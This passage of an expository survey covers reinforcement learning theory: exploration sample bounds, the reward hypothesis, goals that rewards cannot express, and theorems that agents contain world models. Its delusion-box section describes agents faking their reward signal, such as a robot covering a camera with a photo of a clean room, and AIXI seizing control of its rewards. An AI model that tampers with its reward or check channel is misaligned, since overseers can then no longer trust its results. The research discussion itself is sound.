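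The algorithm needs at most about $S^2AH^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors and terms that matter less when $\varepsilon$ is small. Jin and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least about $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. Learning to pursue one known goal takes about $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so preparing for every goal takes about $S$ times as many.

Later work closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds. Two algorithms published in 2021 reduced $H^5$ to $H^4$ and then to $H^3$. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that $H^3$ is the best possible when the effects of actions can differ from one step of an episode to the next. In that setting, one known goal takes about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so preparing for every goal still takes roughly $S$ times as many, or 100 times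 as many in a world with 100 states, apart from constants and logarithms.

The extra factor comes from the number of places an action can lead. In the simplest part of Jin and colleagues' proof, the agent starts in one room, and each action takes it to one of many other rooms with nearly equal probability. If the agent knows which rooms give reward, it only has to estimate each action's average reward, and small errors about individual rooms mostly cancel out. But if the agent learns the goal later, the only rooms that give reward may be those whose probabilities it overestimated for a particular action, and then the errors add up. The agent therefore has to estimate the probability of reaching each room under each action, and the number of these probabilities grows with the number of rooms.

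The full proof places many such starting rooms at the ends of a branching path. The reward function determines which one matters, and the agent has to prepare for all of them. The starting rooms contribute one factor of $S$, and the rooms the agent can reach from them contribute another.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls the extra factor "the price of reward generality". By its calculation, preparing for every goal takes fewer samples than learning each goal separately once there are more than about $S$ goals. But separate learning is a weak baseline, because an agent can use what it learns about the world while pursuing one goal to pursue others.

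*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows how much this sharing reduces the number of episodes an agent needs. The agent receives a list of $M$ goals before it starts. It practises one goal at a time, uses all its experience to improve a single model of the world, and practises more on goals where it is still unsure what it can achieve. Learning all $M$ goals this way takes about $\log M$ times as many episodes as learning one, instead of $M$ times as many. For 1,000 goals, the logarithm is about 7 in base $e$ or 10 in base 2.

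The agent doesn't need to see the list of goals in advance. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it can explore first and receive the goals afterwards, using about as much data as it would need for one known goal, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result requires that $\varepsilon$ is small, that the number of goals grows no faster than a polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$, and that nobody chooses the goals after looking at the agent's data.

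| Goals the agent must be ready for | Episodes needed, ignoring constants and most logarithms |
|---|---|
| One known goal | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| A known list of $M$ goals, with $\log M$ at most $S$ | $SAH^3 \log M/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Any goal, including one designed to exploit the agent's errors | $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ |

The last two rows are connected. As an agent gathers more data, the chance that it is badly wrong about any one goal falls exponentially, so a modest amount of extra data protects against many goals at once. There are $2^S$ ways to choose which of $S$ rooms pay, and the logarithm of $2^S$ is proportional to $S$. Chen and Zhang's lower bound accordingly grows with $\log M$ or $S$, whichever is smaller. *Preparing for a long list of goals is cheap, and the full price applies only when the list is so long that it can include a goal to exploit every error.*

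These results measure how much exploration an agent needs to learn a world, and that exploration does not count towards a score. Jin and colleagues point out that their results also apply if the agent must learn the rewards from experience, because learning the reward is "typically not the statistical barrier". An agent that explores thoroughly tries every important action many times anyway, and can record the reward each one gives.

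That is reassuring for a small world that restarts, but less so for the lock, where the agent has only the reward to learn, or for a world where it can't repeat an experiment. The bounds also become enormous in Legg and Hutter's framework, because goals there can depend on the whole history. Each history then needs its own state, and 20 choices between two actions already produce more than a million histories.

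### When do the two kinds of test agree?

A test gives similar scores whether it states or withholds the goal if the agent can learn the goal quickly compared with how long it can use it. Suppose the environment has $N$ rounds, each gives a reward of at most $1/N$, and nothing the agent does while learning reduces the rewards available later. An agent that takes $m$ rounds to work out the goal, and then acts as well as one that knew it from the start, scores at most $m/N$ lower than that agent. This is why the searching agent loses about 0.05 on the lock with 10,000 attempts.

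Frequent and informative rewards keep $m$ small, and a long lifetime makes $N$ large. If mistakes are irreversible, the bound does not apply, however long the lifetime. In Hutter's pair of environments, the first action determines all later reward, so a longer lifetime only increases the loss.

Legg and Hutter report that AIXI converges to optimal performance in every environment where a general agent can. These include many environments where mistakes are recoverable, such as repeated choices between slot machines with unknown odds. But an agent can converge after most of the reward is gone. On the lock that gives a reward of $2^{-k}$, the searching agent eventually finds the code but scores only about 0.001.

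We can't say how much having to discover goals lowers an agent's universal intelligence score overall, because nobody can calculate how much of the measure's weight falls on environments that give the agent time to explore and recover from mistakes. For a particular task, we can find out by testing the agent with and without the goal stated in a form it understands. For example, if an agent opens a lock at once when given the code but fails otherwise, it lacked the code, not the ability to open the lock. If a benchmark always withholds the goal, we can't tell which of these the agent lacked.

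## Which goals cannot be delivered as a reward signal?

Rewards can express any goal that ranks finite histories and weighs risks by their average outcome. They can't express some goals about the endless future, about how likely something was to happen, or about how the agent works inside. Goals about hidden facts cause a different problem, because a reward that depends on a hidden fact also reveals it.

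### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. Legg and Hutter's measure depends on something like this being true, because a goal can enter the formula only as a reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals fit the hypothesis. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, and of lotteries that produce one of several histories at random. Four of their conditions, or axioms, come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern:

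| Axiom | What it requires of any lotteries A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Either A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with C in the same proportion doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B |

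For example, independence means that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when some utility function $u$ gives each history a number and ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Bowling and colleagues note that rewards then follow easily. When a step $t$ extends the history $h$, the reward is the change in utility:

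$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

If the utility goes from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.2, the rewards are 0.3 and −0.1, which add up to 0.2.

Legg and Hutter's environments can't give negative rewards. But if a goal has a deadline, the environment can give no reward until the deadline and then give the whole utility, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. So universal intelligence can include every goal that has a deadline, satisfies the four axioms and has a computable utility function.

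Most work on reinforcement learning uses a simpler kind of reward, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can express a ranking exactly when the ranking also satisfies a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories must multiply the difference in utility between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step. Utility then has the form

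$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

### Goals that need a memory

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found tasks that no reward function can express without a memory of earlier steps. In one, the environment has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state.

Imagine a robot that plays one song in the kitchen and then one in the lounge every evening. It has two songs and mustn't play the same one in both rooms. Let $k_1$ and $k_2$ be the rewards for the two songs in the kitchen, and $l_1$ and $l_2$ the rewards in the lounge. Then

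$$(k_1 + l_2) + (k_2 + l_1) = (k_1 + l_1) + (k_2 + l_2).$$

The left side is the total reward for the two acceptable evenings, and the right side is the total for the two unacceptable ones. Because the totals are equal, the acceptable evenings can't both have higher rewards than the unacceptable ones.

This failure disappears if the reward can depend on the history, as it can in universal intelligence. The environment can remember the song from the kitchen and reward only a different song in the lounge. This takes little memory. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a reward machine, a reward rule with a small memory, can express a ranking of the same kind.

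Tasks that Markov rewards can't express aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 sets at a time, in small worlds that usually had four states and three actions. Each set defined a task. In nearly all the settings they tried, Markov rewards couldn't express some of the tasks. Markov rewards could express a smaller share of the tasks as the acceptable policies became less alike.

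Abel and colleagues also prove that a Markov reward can express a task in each of several worlds even when no single reward function works in all of them. Universal intelligence avoids this problem because each environment has its own reward rule, even where a person would say the goal is the same.

Giving a reward function memory lets it express some additional goals, but not all. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives two examples that Markov rewards can't express. The first is always moving in the same direction, which a reward with memory can express by rewarding each step in the same direction as the first. The second is playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, where no other policy is optimal. Even a reward that depends on the whole history can't express this. A random policy's expected reward is an average over the deterministic policies it might end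 up following, so one of those must do at least as well.

Another of Abel and colleagues' tasks concerns a state that the agent never reaches. For example, a bank may want a guard who would refuse a bribe, but nobody ever offers one. An honest guard and a corrupt one then produce the same history, so they earn the same reward. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the reward hypothesis, because they define goals by what happens. The bank might reject that definition because it also cares what the guard would do if offered a bribe.

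### Limits and variability

Suppose the owner of a self-driving taxi wants as much profit as possible, but won't accept more than a 5% chance of an accident on any day. The slow road earns a profit of 1 with no risk. The motorway earns 3 with a 10% risk, so the owner chooses the slow road.

Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the taxi gets a passenger that day or stays parked. The motorway's expected profit falls to 1.5, and its risk falls to 5%, which the owner accepts. The slow road's expected profit is only 0.5, so the owner now chooses the motorway.

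This reversal violates independence. If the slow road has a higher expected reward than the motorway, it still does when the chance of a trip is halved. A reward scores each history separately, but the owner's limit applies to all possible histories together. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such limits can violate independence and continuity.

Another example is a goal that penalises variability. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1 to add to it. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, with no variance. If the goal subtracts more than 2 for each unit of variance, the second policy is better. A Markov reward can't make it the only optimal policy, but a reward with memory can, if it is given only when the total is exactly 1.

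This trick works for any deterministic policy that a program can carry out, since an environment can reward the agent for doing what that policy would do. It can make the taxi take the right road in either situation, but somebody has to work out the right road first, and the reward rule then contains that answer instead of the goal. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals as behaviour because intelligence would then involve little more than carrying out a given policy.

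### The endless future

Suppose the goal is for a lighthouse lamp to flash infinitely often, with a total reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. However many times the lamp has flashed, it might never flash again. The total would then have to be 0, so the environment can't have given any reward yet. This is true at every step, so the environment never gives any reward, even if the lamp flashes forever.

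Allowing negative rewards wouldn't solve the problem. The running total has to approach 0 if the lamp stays dark for long enough, and 1 if it then flashes for long enough. If ever longer dark and flashing spells alternate, the total could keep swinging between values near 0 and values near 1, so it would never settle at 1 even though the lamp flashes infinitely often.

The environment could instead give a reward of $2^{-k}$ for the $k$th flash. The total would be 1 if the lamp flashed forever and about 0.999 if it flashed only ten times. That is a different goal, because an agent could give up after ten flashes and lose almost no reward.

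Some rewards within the cap leave an agent with no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which an agent receives a single reward of $1 - 1/t$ if it first takes a certain action at step $t$. It is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Universal intelligence can still score agents in this environment, but for any agent, another could score higher.

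The paper rules out such cases by requiring utility functions to be continuous, which here means that events far enough in the future can hardly change the utility. This requirement excludes the lighthouse goal. It is different from the continuity axiom, despite its name.

### When one outcome outweighs any number of others

Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that some goals need rewards that ordinary numbers cannot express. Suppose a surgical robot could perform an endless series of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the one before, but all significantly better than killing the patient. If a significant difference means a gap of at least $r$ in reward, the $n$th procedure after the first has a reward at least $nr$ lower than the first. Eventually the reward falls below any finite number assigned to killing the patient.

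One could keep the order by shrinking the gaps, for instance with rewards of −½, −¾, −⅞ and so on for the procedures and −1 for killing the patient. But the later procedures would then get almost the same reward as killing the patient.

Alexander uses an agent with two buttons to show that a very large number can't stand in for infinity. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing on other presses. If we replace the infinite reward with 1,000,000, the agent eventually stops pressing blue. After press 1,048,576, the next blue reward takes another 1,048,576 presses, and pressing red that many times earns more than 1,000,000.

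The blue reward could instead grow with the wait. Alexander objects that this builds the right actions into the reward, which designers can do only in environments they fully understand. This objection is weaker against universal intelligence, which includes every computable reward rule within the cap, whether or not anyone could design it. For example, some environments shrink the red rewards so that all the remaining ones add up to less than the next blue reward.

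Finite rewards cannot express a refusal to take any risk of death. If a benefit has a reward of 1 and death has a reward of −1,000,000, an agent will accept a risk of death slightly below one in a million to get the benefit. A goal that forbids every such risk violates the continuity axiom. Few people have such goals in practice, since a surgeon who refused every risk of death would never operate.

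Alexander suggests telling agents which outcomes are preferable instead of giving them numerical rewards, or using rewards from number systems that include infinite values. Alexander thinks the surreal numbers, a very large system of this kind, seem the most promising, though hardly practical.

### Facts the agent can't see

An agent can have goals whose success it doesn't directly perceive. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) introduces such goals with an example. Alice, who lives in Dominica, gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone's life in Africa, but she will probably never see the result.

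A program for an environment can keep track of both Alice and people in Africa, and reward her for each life she saves. But she could then find the best charity by trial and error, without reading any reports, so the reward would remove some of what makes the real problem hard.

A coin in a sealed box shows how much difference this can make. Someone flips the coin once, and in each of 1,000 rounds the agent has to say whether it landed heads or tails. The goal is to be right as often as possible, and each correct answer is worth 0.001.

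| What the environment pays | Highest possible expected total |
|---|---|
| 0.001 immediately after each correct answer | 0.9995 |
| 0.001 for each correct answer, all after the last round | 0.5 |
| 0.0005 after every answer, right or wrong | 0.5 |

In the first version, the agent learns what the coin shows from its first reward. In the second, the reward arrives too late to help. An environment can therefore keep a fact hidden from the agent if there is a last relevant action and it waits until after that action to give the reward.

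But in universal intelligence, agents also rely on rewards to find out what their goal is. An agent that receives no reward until the last round can't learn from its rewards that it should name the side of the coin, so the environment has to convey the goal in some other way. Immediate rewards can reveal the goal, but they also reveal the side of the coin.

The third version applies a general method that Kosoy describes. The environment replaces the true reward with its expected value, given everything the agent has observed so far. This keeps the expected total reward the same for any policy. If the agent finds a way to look into the box, the reward for a correct answer rises to 0.001, but the agent learns nothing from the reward that it didn't already learn by looking. The drawback is that the reward rule is more complicated, because it has to include probabilities for the hidden fact and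 update them.

The method also changes how much an agent could gain by knowing the true environment. Kosoy measures this gain with regret, the difference between an agent's result and that of an agent that knows the environment from the start. In the original problem, an agent that knows how the coin landed gets 1 and any other agent gets 0.5 on average, so the regret is 0.5. After the replacement both get 0.5, so the regret is 0 and no longer reflects what the agent doesn't know.

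An agent cannot learn what is inside a box that nobody can ever open. Kosoy therefore limits rewards to facts that could make some observable difference. She proves that for every reward of this kind, some experiment gives an estimate of the reward that is right on average, though running the experiment may reduce the reward. In one of her examples, an agent uses levers to make paperclips inside a box and can open a shutter to check them. Opening the shutter also makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips, so the agent has to keep it closed most of the time.

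Kosoy also proves an upper bound on regret for an agent that occasionally interrupts its work to run such experiments. The result assumes that the agent can see the state of the world, but not that state's value, and that it can't make irreversible mistakes. For example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight might be able to tell the metals apart but have to find out which is heavier.

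Goals that extend past the agent's death are harder to handle. A robot bodyguard may have to block a bullet with its own body. Whether the person survives still matters, but the robot can no longer observe anything, so it can't receive a later reward. Just before the bullet hits, an environment could give the robot a reward equal to the expected value of the person's survival. Since the robot can't act afterwards, this expected value covers everything its choices could still affect.

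### The delusion box

A reward signal is also part of the world, so an agent might be able to change it. Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI would eventually seize control of its rewards. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a simple model of how an agent could do this.

They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program $d_t$ for the box. If the inner environment produces $o^e_t$, the agent receives

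$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t),$$

which includes its reward. At first the program passes everything on unchanged.

An agent that maximises reward will program the box to show the highest reward, 1, at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. At worst, using a box that doesn't exist earns nothing, while behaving normally without one earns 1 per step. Even then, using the box is better if

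$$P > P\bar r + (1 - P), \quad \text{that is, if} \quad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

With $\bar r = 0.5$, the agent uses the box once it is more than two thirds sure that it has one.

Giving the agent a goal of its own doesn't necessarily prevent this. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that wants to see a certain sequence of observations as soon as possible, and argue that it will use the box to show itself that sequence. An agent that wants to predict its observations will use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the inner environment by watching the output of its own program.

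A better reward rule wouldn't help either, because the agent can replace whatever reward the rule produces. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) therefore lists delusion boxes and badly specified reward functions as separate reasons people consider reinforcement learning unsafe.

An agent that cares about the state of the world can reason differently. Suppose a robot has to keep a room clean, and a camera checks the result. Cleaning works 90% of the time, but taping a photograph of a clean room over the lens always passes the check.

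| Plan | Expected reward from the camera | Expected utility of the room's actual state |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tape a photograph over the lens | 1 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the utility in the last column uses its model of the world to predict the state of the room, not just what the camera will show, so it has no reason to cover the lens.

This depends on the model being accurate. Hibbard accepts this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but replies that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

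If a utility function over histories depends only on observations, it gives a photograph of a clean room placed over the robot's camera lens the same value as a clean room. If it also depends on actions, it can give a low value to histories in which the robot covers the lens, but its designers have to anticipate the other ways of fooling the camera.

### Is the agent cheating?

Under Legg and Hutter's measure, a robot that covers the camera lens gets a high score if this brings it reward. A defender can reply that the score is correct for the environment as defined. The goal in that environment is to make the camera show a clean room, and the robot does so. Calling this cheating appeals to the designer's intent, which isn't part of $\mu$.

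The measure also contains environments that reward the robot for the actual state of the room, regardless of what the camera shows, so covering the lens earns nothing in them. An agent that does well in both kinds of environment has to find out which kind it is in.

So the delusion box is not an error in the formula, but it does affect what a high score means. A physical agent receives its reward through something like a camera, a wire or a person pressing a button, and it might be able to tamper with that channel. An agent with a high score may be good at cleaning rooms, at fooling cameras or at both, and Legg and Hutter's formula adds up these successes without distinguishing between them.

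### Replacing the reward with a utility function

Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter cite AIXI's incentive to seek power as a reason to extend the agent beyond rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, they let AIXI maximise any continuous utility function over histories and prove that an optimal policy always exists. People could then specify the goal as a separate part of the agent.

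This extension allows many more goals, but it doesn't by itself solve the delusion box problem. Ring and Orseau's agent with a goal about its observations already has a utility function over histories. The new framework lets designers choose a better utility function, but it doesn't specify which one.

With a utility function, designers must also decide whether the missing probability from programs that stop responding means the agent's death or ignorance about what comes next. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$.

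| Policy | Value if the end means death | Value if the end means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If the end means death, the agent gets no reward afterwards, so the safe policy is better. If it means ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst possible future. But the lowest reward in this example is 1, so even the worst future adds 2/3 to the value of the risky policy and makes it the better one. The two interpretations give the same result if the lowest possible reward is 0.

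The pessimistic method also has a technical advantage for non-negative utilities. Under suitable conditions, a program can approximate the resulting values from below, which isn't always possible if the end is interpreted as death. Wyeth and Hutter don't consider this advantage a reason to be pessimistic, and suggest looking for a better-justified way to handle the missing predictions.

### Goals about the agent itself

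Because Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on an agent's behaviour, an environment can't reward the agent for using less electricity to choose the same actions, for keeping its program intact, or for being a guard who would refuse a bribe if offered one.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) propose a measure that puts the agent inside its environment. They start from Legg's measure and add limits on computing time and memory, following earlier work by Stuart Russell. They then move the agent's program and memory into the environment, so the environment can change both. The environment also runs the program, so the agent has only as much computing power as the environment provides.

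Separate actions and observations are no longer necessary. If $\pi_t$ is the state of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, the value of a history of such states is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state, $u$ is the utility, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step $t$. The only choice is the initial program $\pi_1$, which has a maximum length. The best agent is the program with the highest value $V(\pi_1)$.

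Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart", and the utility is 1 while the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to find ways to avoid them, but it doesn't need to contain a description of the goal.

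The measure puts the agent into the environment but takes out the goal, which Legg and Hutter had folded in, so someone has to choose the utility function $u$ separately. This function can depend on the agent's own program. A bank could in principle assign a higher utility to guards whose programs would refuse a bribe, but it would still have to work out what each program would do.

An environment with access to the agent's program can also discriminate between agents. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. An environment in Legg and Hutter's measure can't discriminate between agents that behave identically.

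Ring and Orseau (2011) consider a simplified case in which the environment may replace an agent's program with one that does nothing useful. If the agent has a delusion box, which lets it fake its rewards, the original program can always get the maximum reward and only has to avoid being replaced. They argue that the optimal reward maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

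*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) adds an account of what such an agent could believe about itself. Its agents consider possible universes, each containing both the agent and its surroundings. They predict their own actions as well as their observations, and what they learn about one can change their beliefs about the other. These agents are still reinforcement learners, so the framework keeps the goal in the reward, unlike Orseau and Ring's measure.

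The agents' predictions can become accurate only if the true universe is among those they consider. This is hard to arrange when the universe contains other agents making equally sophisticated predictions about them. Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that lets idealised agents reason about one another without an endless regress.

The difference affects behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Suppose an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. If it considers its choice separate from the rest of the world, it will betray its copy. One of Meulemans and colleagues' agents can treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, and cooperate.

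Legg and Hutter's measure has no single environment for the test "play against a copy of yourself", because each agent needs a different opponent and so a different environment. AIXI can't take the test at all, since it is uncomputable and no computable environment can contain a copy of it.

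## Does mastering many goals require different knowledge from mastering many environments?

Yes, an agent that achieves many goals in one world has to know how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, while an agent that achieves one goal as parts of its world change has to know what causes what. The second task requires more knowledge of whatever affects the goal, but no knowledge of anything else. Two theorems make these claims precise, and both work by using only an agent's choices to recover what it must have learned.

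### Many goals in one world

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind worked on both theorems. The later one, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), keeps the world fixed and varies the goal. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and these probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. The world contains no rewards.

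A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of simple goals to achieve in order. A composite goal is a choice between such lists, and its depth $n$ is the length of the longest list. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

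The agent receives the goal as an input. Its failure rate $\delta$ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent:

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\, \max_\pi P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

for every composite goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it at least 60% of the time.

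### Finding a probability from a choice

Suppose a robot faces a door that sticks. Each push gets the robot through with probability 0.3, and it can always come back and try again. To find this probability from the robot's behaviour, we can give it a choice of two goals. One is to wave and then push the door ten times, with at most $k$ pushes succeeding. The other is to beep and then push ten times, with more than $k$ succeeding. The robot can't influence how many pushes succeed, so it should choose the more likely goal, and its first action shows which one it chose.

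| $k$ | Chance that at most $k$ pushes succeed | Chance that more than $k$ succeed | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Beep |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Beep |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Beep |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Wave |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Wave |

An optimal robot switches from beeping to waving at $k = 3$, and 3 successes out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose any goal that is at least half as likely to be achieved as the other, so it could switch at $k = 2$, 3 or 4.

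Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a full set of transition probabilities, which Richens and colleagues call a world model. If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat P$ the estimate, they prove that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each push adds two steps to the goal, so 100 pushes make a goal of depth 201. With a failure rate of 0.2, the estimate for the sticky door is off by at most 0.051. Longer goals can make up for a higher failure rate. With a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most 0.014 if the bound still holds for goals with 10,000 pushes.

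The agent can know much less about rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the error after 100 pushes could be 0.003, three times the probability, even if the agent always performs optimally.

The researchers tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. At a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. However, the agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that one can recover a model from behaviour but does not show that agents trained without a model acquire one.

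### Which goals require this knowledge?

An agent can master many goals without knowing any transition probabilities. To maximise its chance of being through the door at the next step, the robot only needs to know that pushing works better than waiting. It would push whether the probability of success was 0.3 or 0.9. Richens and colleagues prove that optimal behaviour on every one-step goal puts no limit on any transition probability. In a world with 20 states, this result covers over a million goals, one for each set of states the agent could aim to reach next.

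The goals that reveal probabilities make the agent compare long sequences of events, but they can be quite simple. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, uses choices between only two sequences, such as one successful push or several failures in a row. At the sticky door, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.343, and of four, 0.240. An optimal robot therefore prefers three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. These two choices alone show that the probability of success is between 0.276 and 0.318.

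Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that can't see the whole state. For random agents, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two goals could achieve half of the best possible result even though its choices revealed nothing.

This extension also shows how little these goals can require. They have no deadline, so an agent can wander at random until it is back at the door. It only has to work out at the start which sequence is more likely. Cifuentes points out that penalising delay might make the result false. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If goals referred only to observations, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal while knowing nothing about the underlying world.

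Both of these results limit the agent's failure on each goal, but universal intelligence is an average, so a high-scoring agent may still fail at many goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the per-goal limit with one on average performance over a set of bets about future observations. An agent that does well on average must usually pick the better side of a bet, unless the odds are nearly even. Its choices on the same bet at many thresholds reveal the exact probability, which a single even bet doesn't.

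### One goal in many versions of a world

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) keep the goal fixed and vary the world. They describe the world as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on some of the variables.

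The theorem assumes that the decision affects utility directly, not by changing the rest of the world. Predicting an illness fits this assumption, but walking through a building does not. The best decision must also depend on the world's probabilities, because otherwise an agent could do well without knowing anything about them. The result holds for almost all worlds that meet these conditions. The exceptions require exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how much utility varies but never its average.

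The agent has to cope with local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as forcing the sky to be cloudy or moving an object a fixed distance. It also has to cope with random mixtures of these interventions. The agent receives a description of each change, and its expected utility must always be within $\delta$ of the best possible.

Suppose a walker decides whether to take an umbrella before looking outside. Her utility is 1 if she has an umbrella in the rain or no umbrella in dry weather, and 0 otherwise. Clouds bring rain with probability 0.8. A machine makes the sky cloudy with probability $m$ and prevents rain the rest of the time. The chance of rain is then $0.8m$, so she should take the umbrella when $0.8m > 0.5$, which means $m > 0.625$. Anyone who sees her switch at that point can calculate that clouds bring rain with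 probability $0.5/0.625 = 0.8$.

The same method can reveal the direction of cause and effect. If rain caused clouds instead, forcing the sky to be cloudy or clear would not change the chance of rain, and the walker would switch at the same point in both cases. The proof works backwards from utility, first to its direct causes and then to their causes. For an optimal agent, it recovers the whole diagram and all the probabilities upstream of utility. For an agent with small regret $\delta$, the errors grow in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be missing.

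The theorem doesn't cover the rest of the world. The walker doesn't need to know whether rain will flood her cellar, because a flood there doesn't affect her utility.

### Does either kind of knowledge include the other?

| | Many goals, one world | One goal, many versions of a world |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The transition probabilities | The utility function |
| Varies | Sequences of states and actions to achieve | The values of the world's variables |
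| Input to the agent | The goal | The change to the world |
| Effect of the agent's actions | They change the state | They affect only utility |
| Knowledge recovered | How likely each action is to lead to each next state | Causes and probabilities of everything upstream of utility |

Neither theorem implies the other, because one concerns actions that change the world and the other assumes that actions don't change it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) narrow this gap in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They prove that an agent robust to distribution shifts must learn a causal model even when its actions affect its environment, as a factory robot's do when it moves things around. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which changes the traffic it has to drive through.

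Richens and colleagues argue that coping with changes to the world takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose that, whatever a farm robot does, the next hour is cloudy and rainy with probability 0.4, cloudy and dry with probability 0.1, and clear and dry with probability 0.5. The robot can plan for any goal with these numbers, but it can't tell from them whether clouds cause rain or rain causes clouds. If someone disperses the clouds, the chance of rain falls to 0 in the first case and stays at 0.4 in the second.

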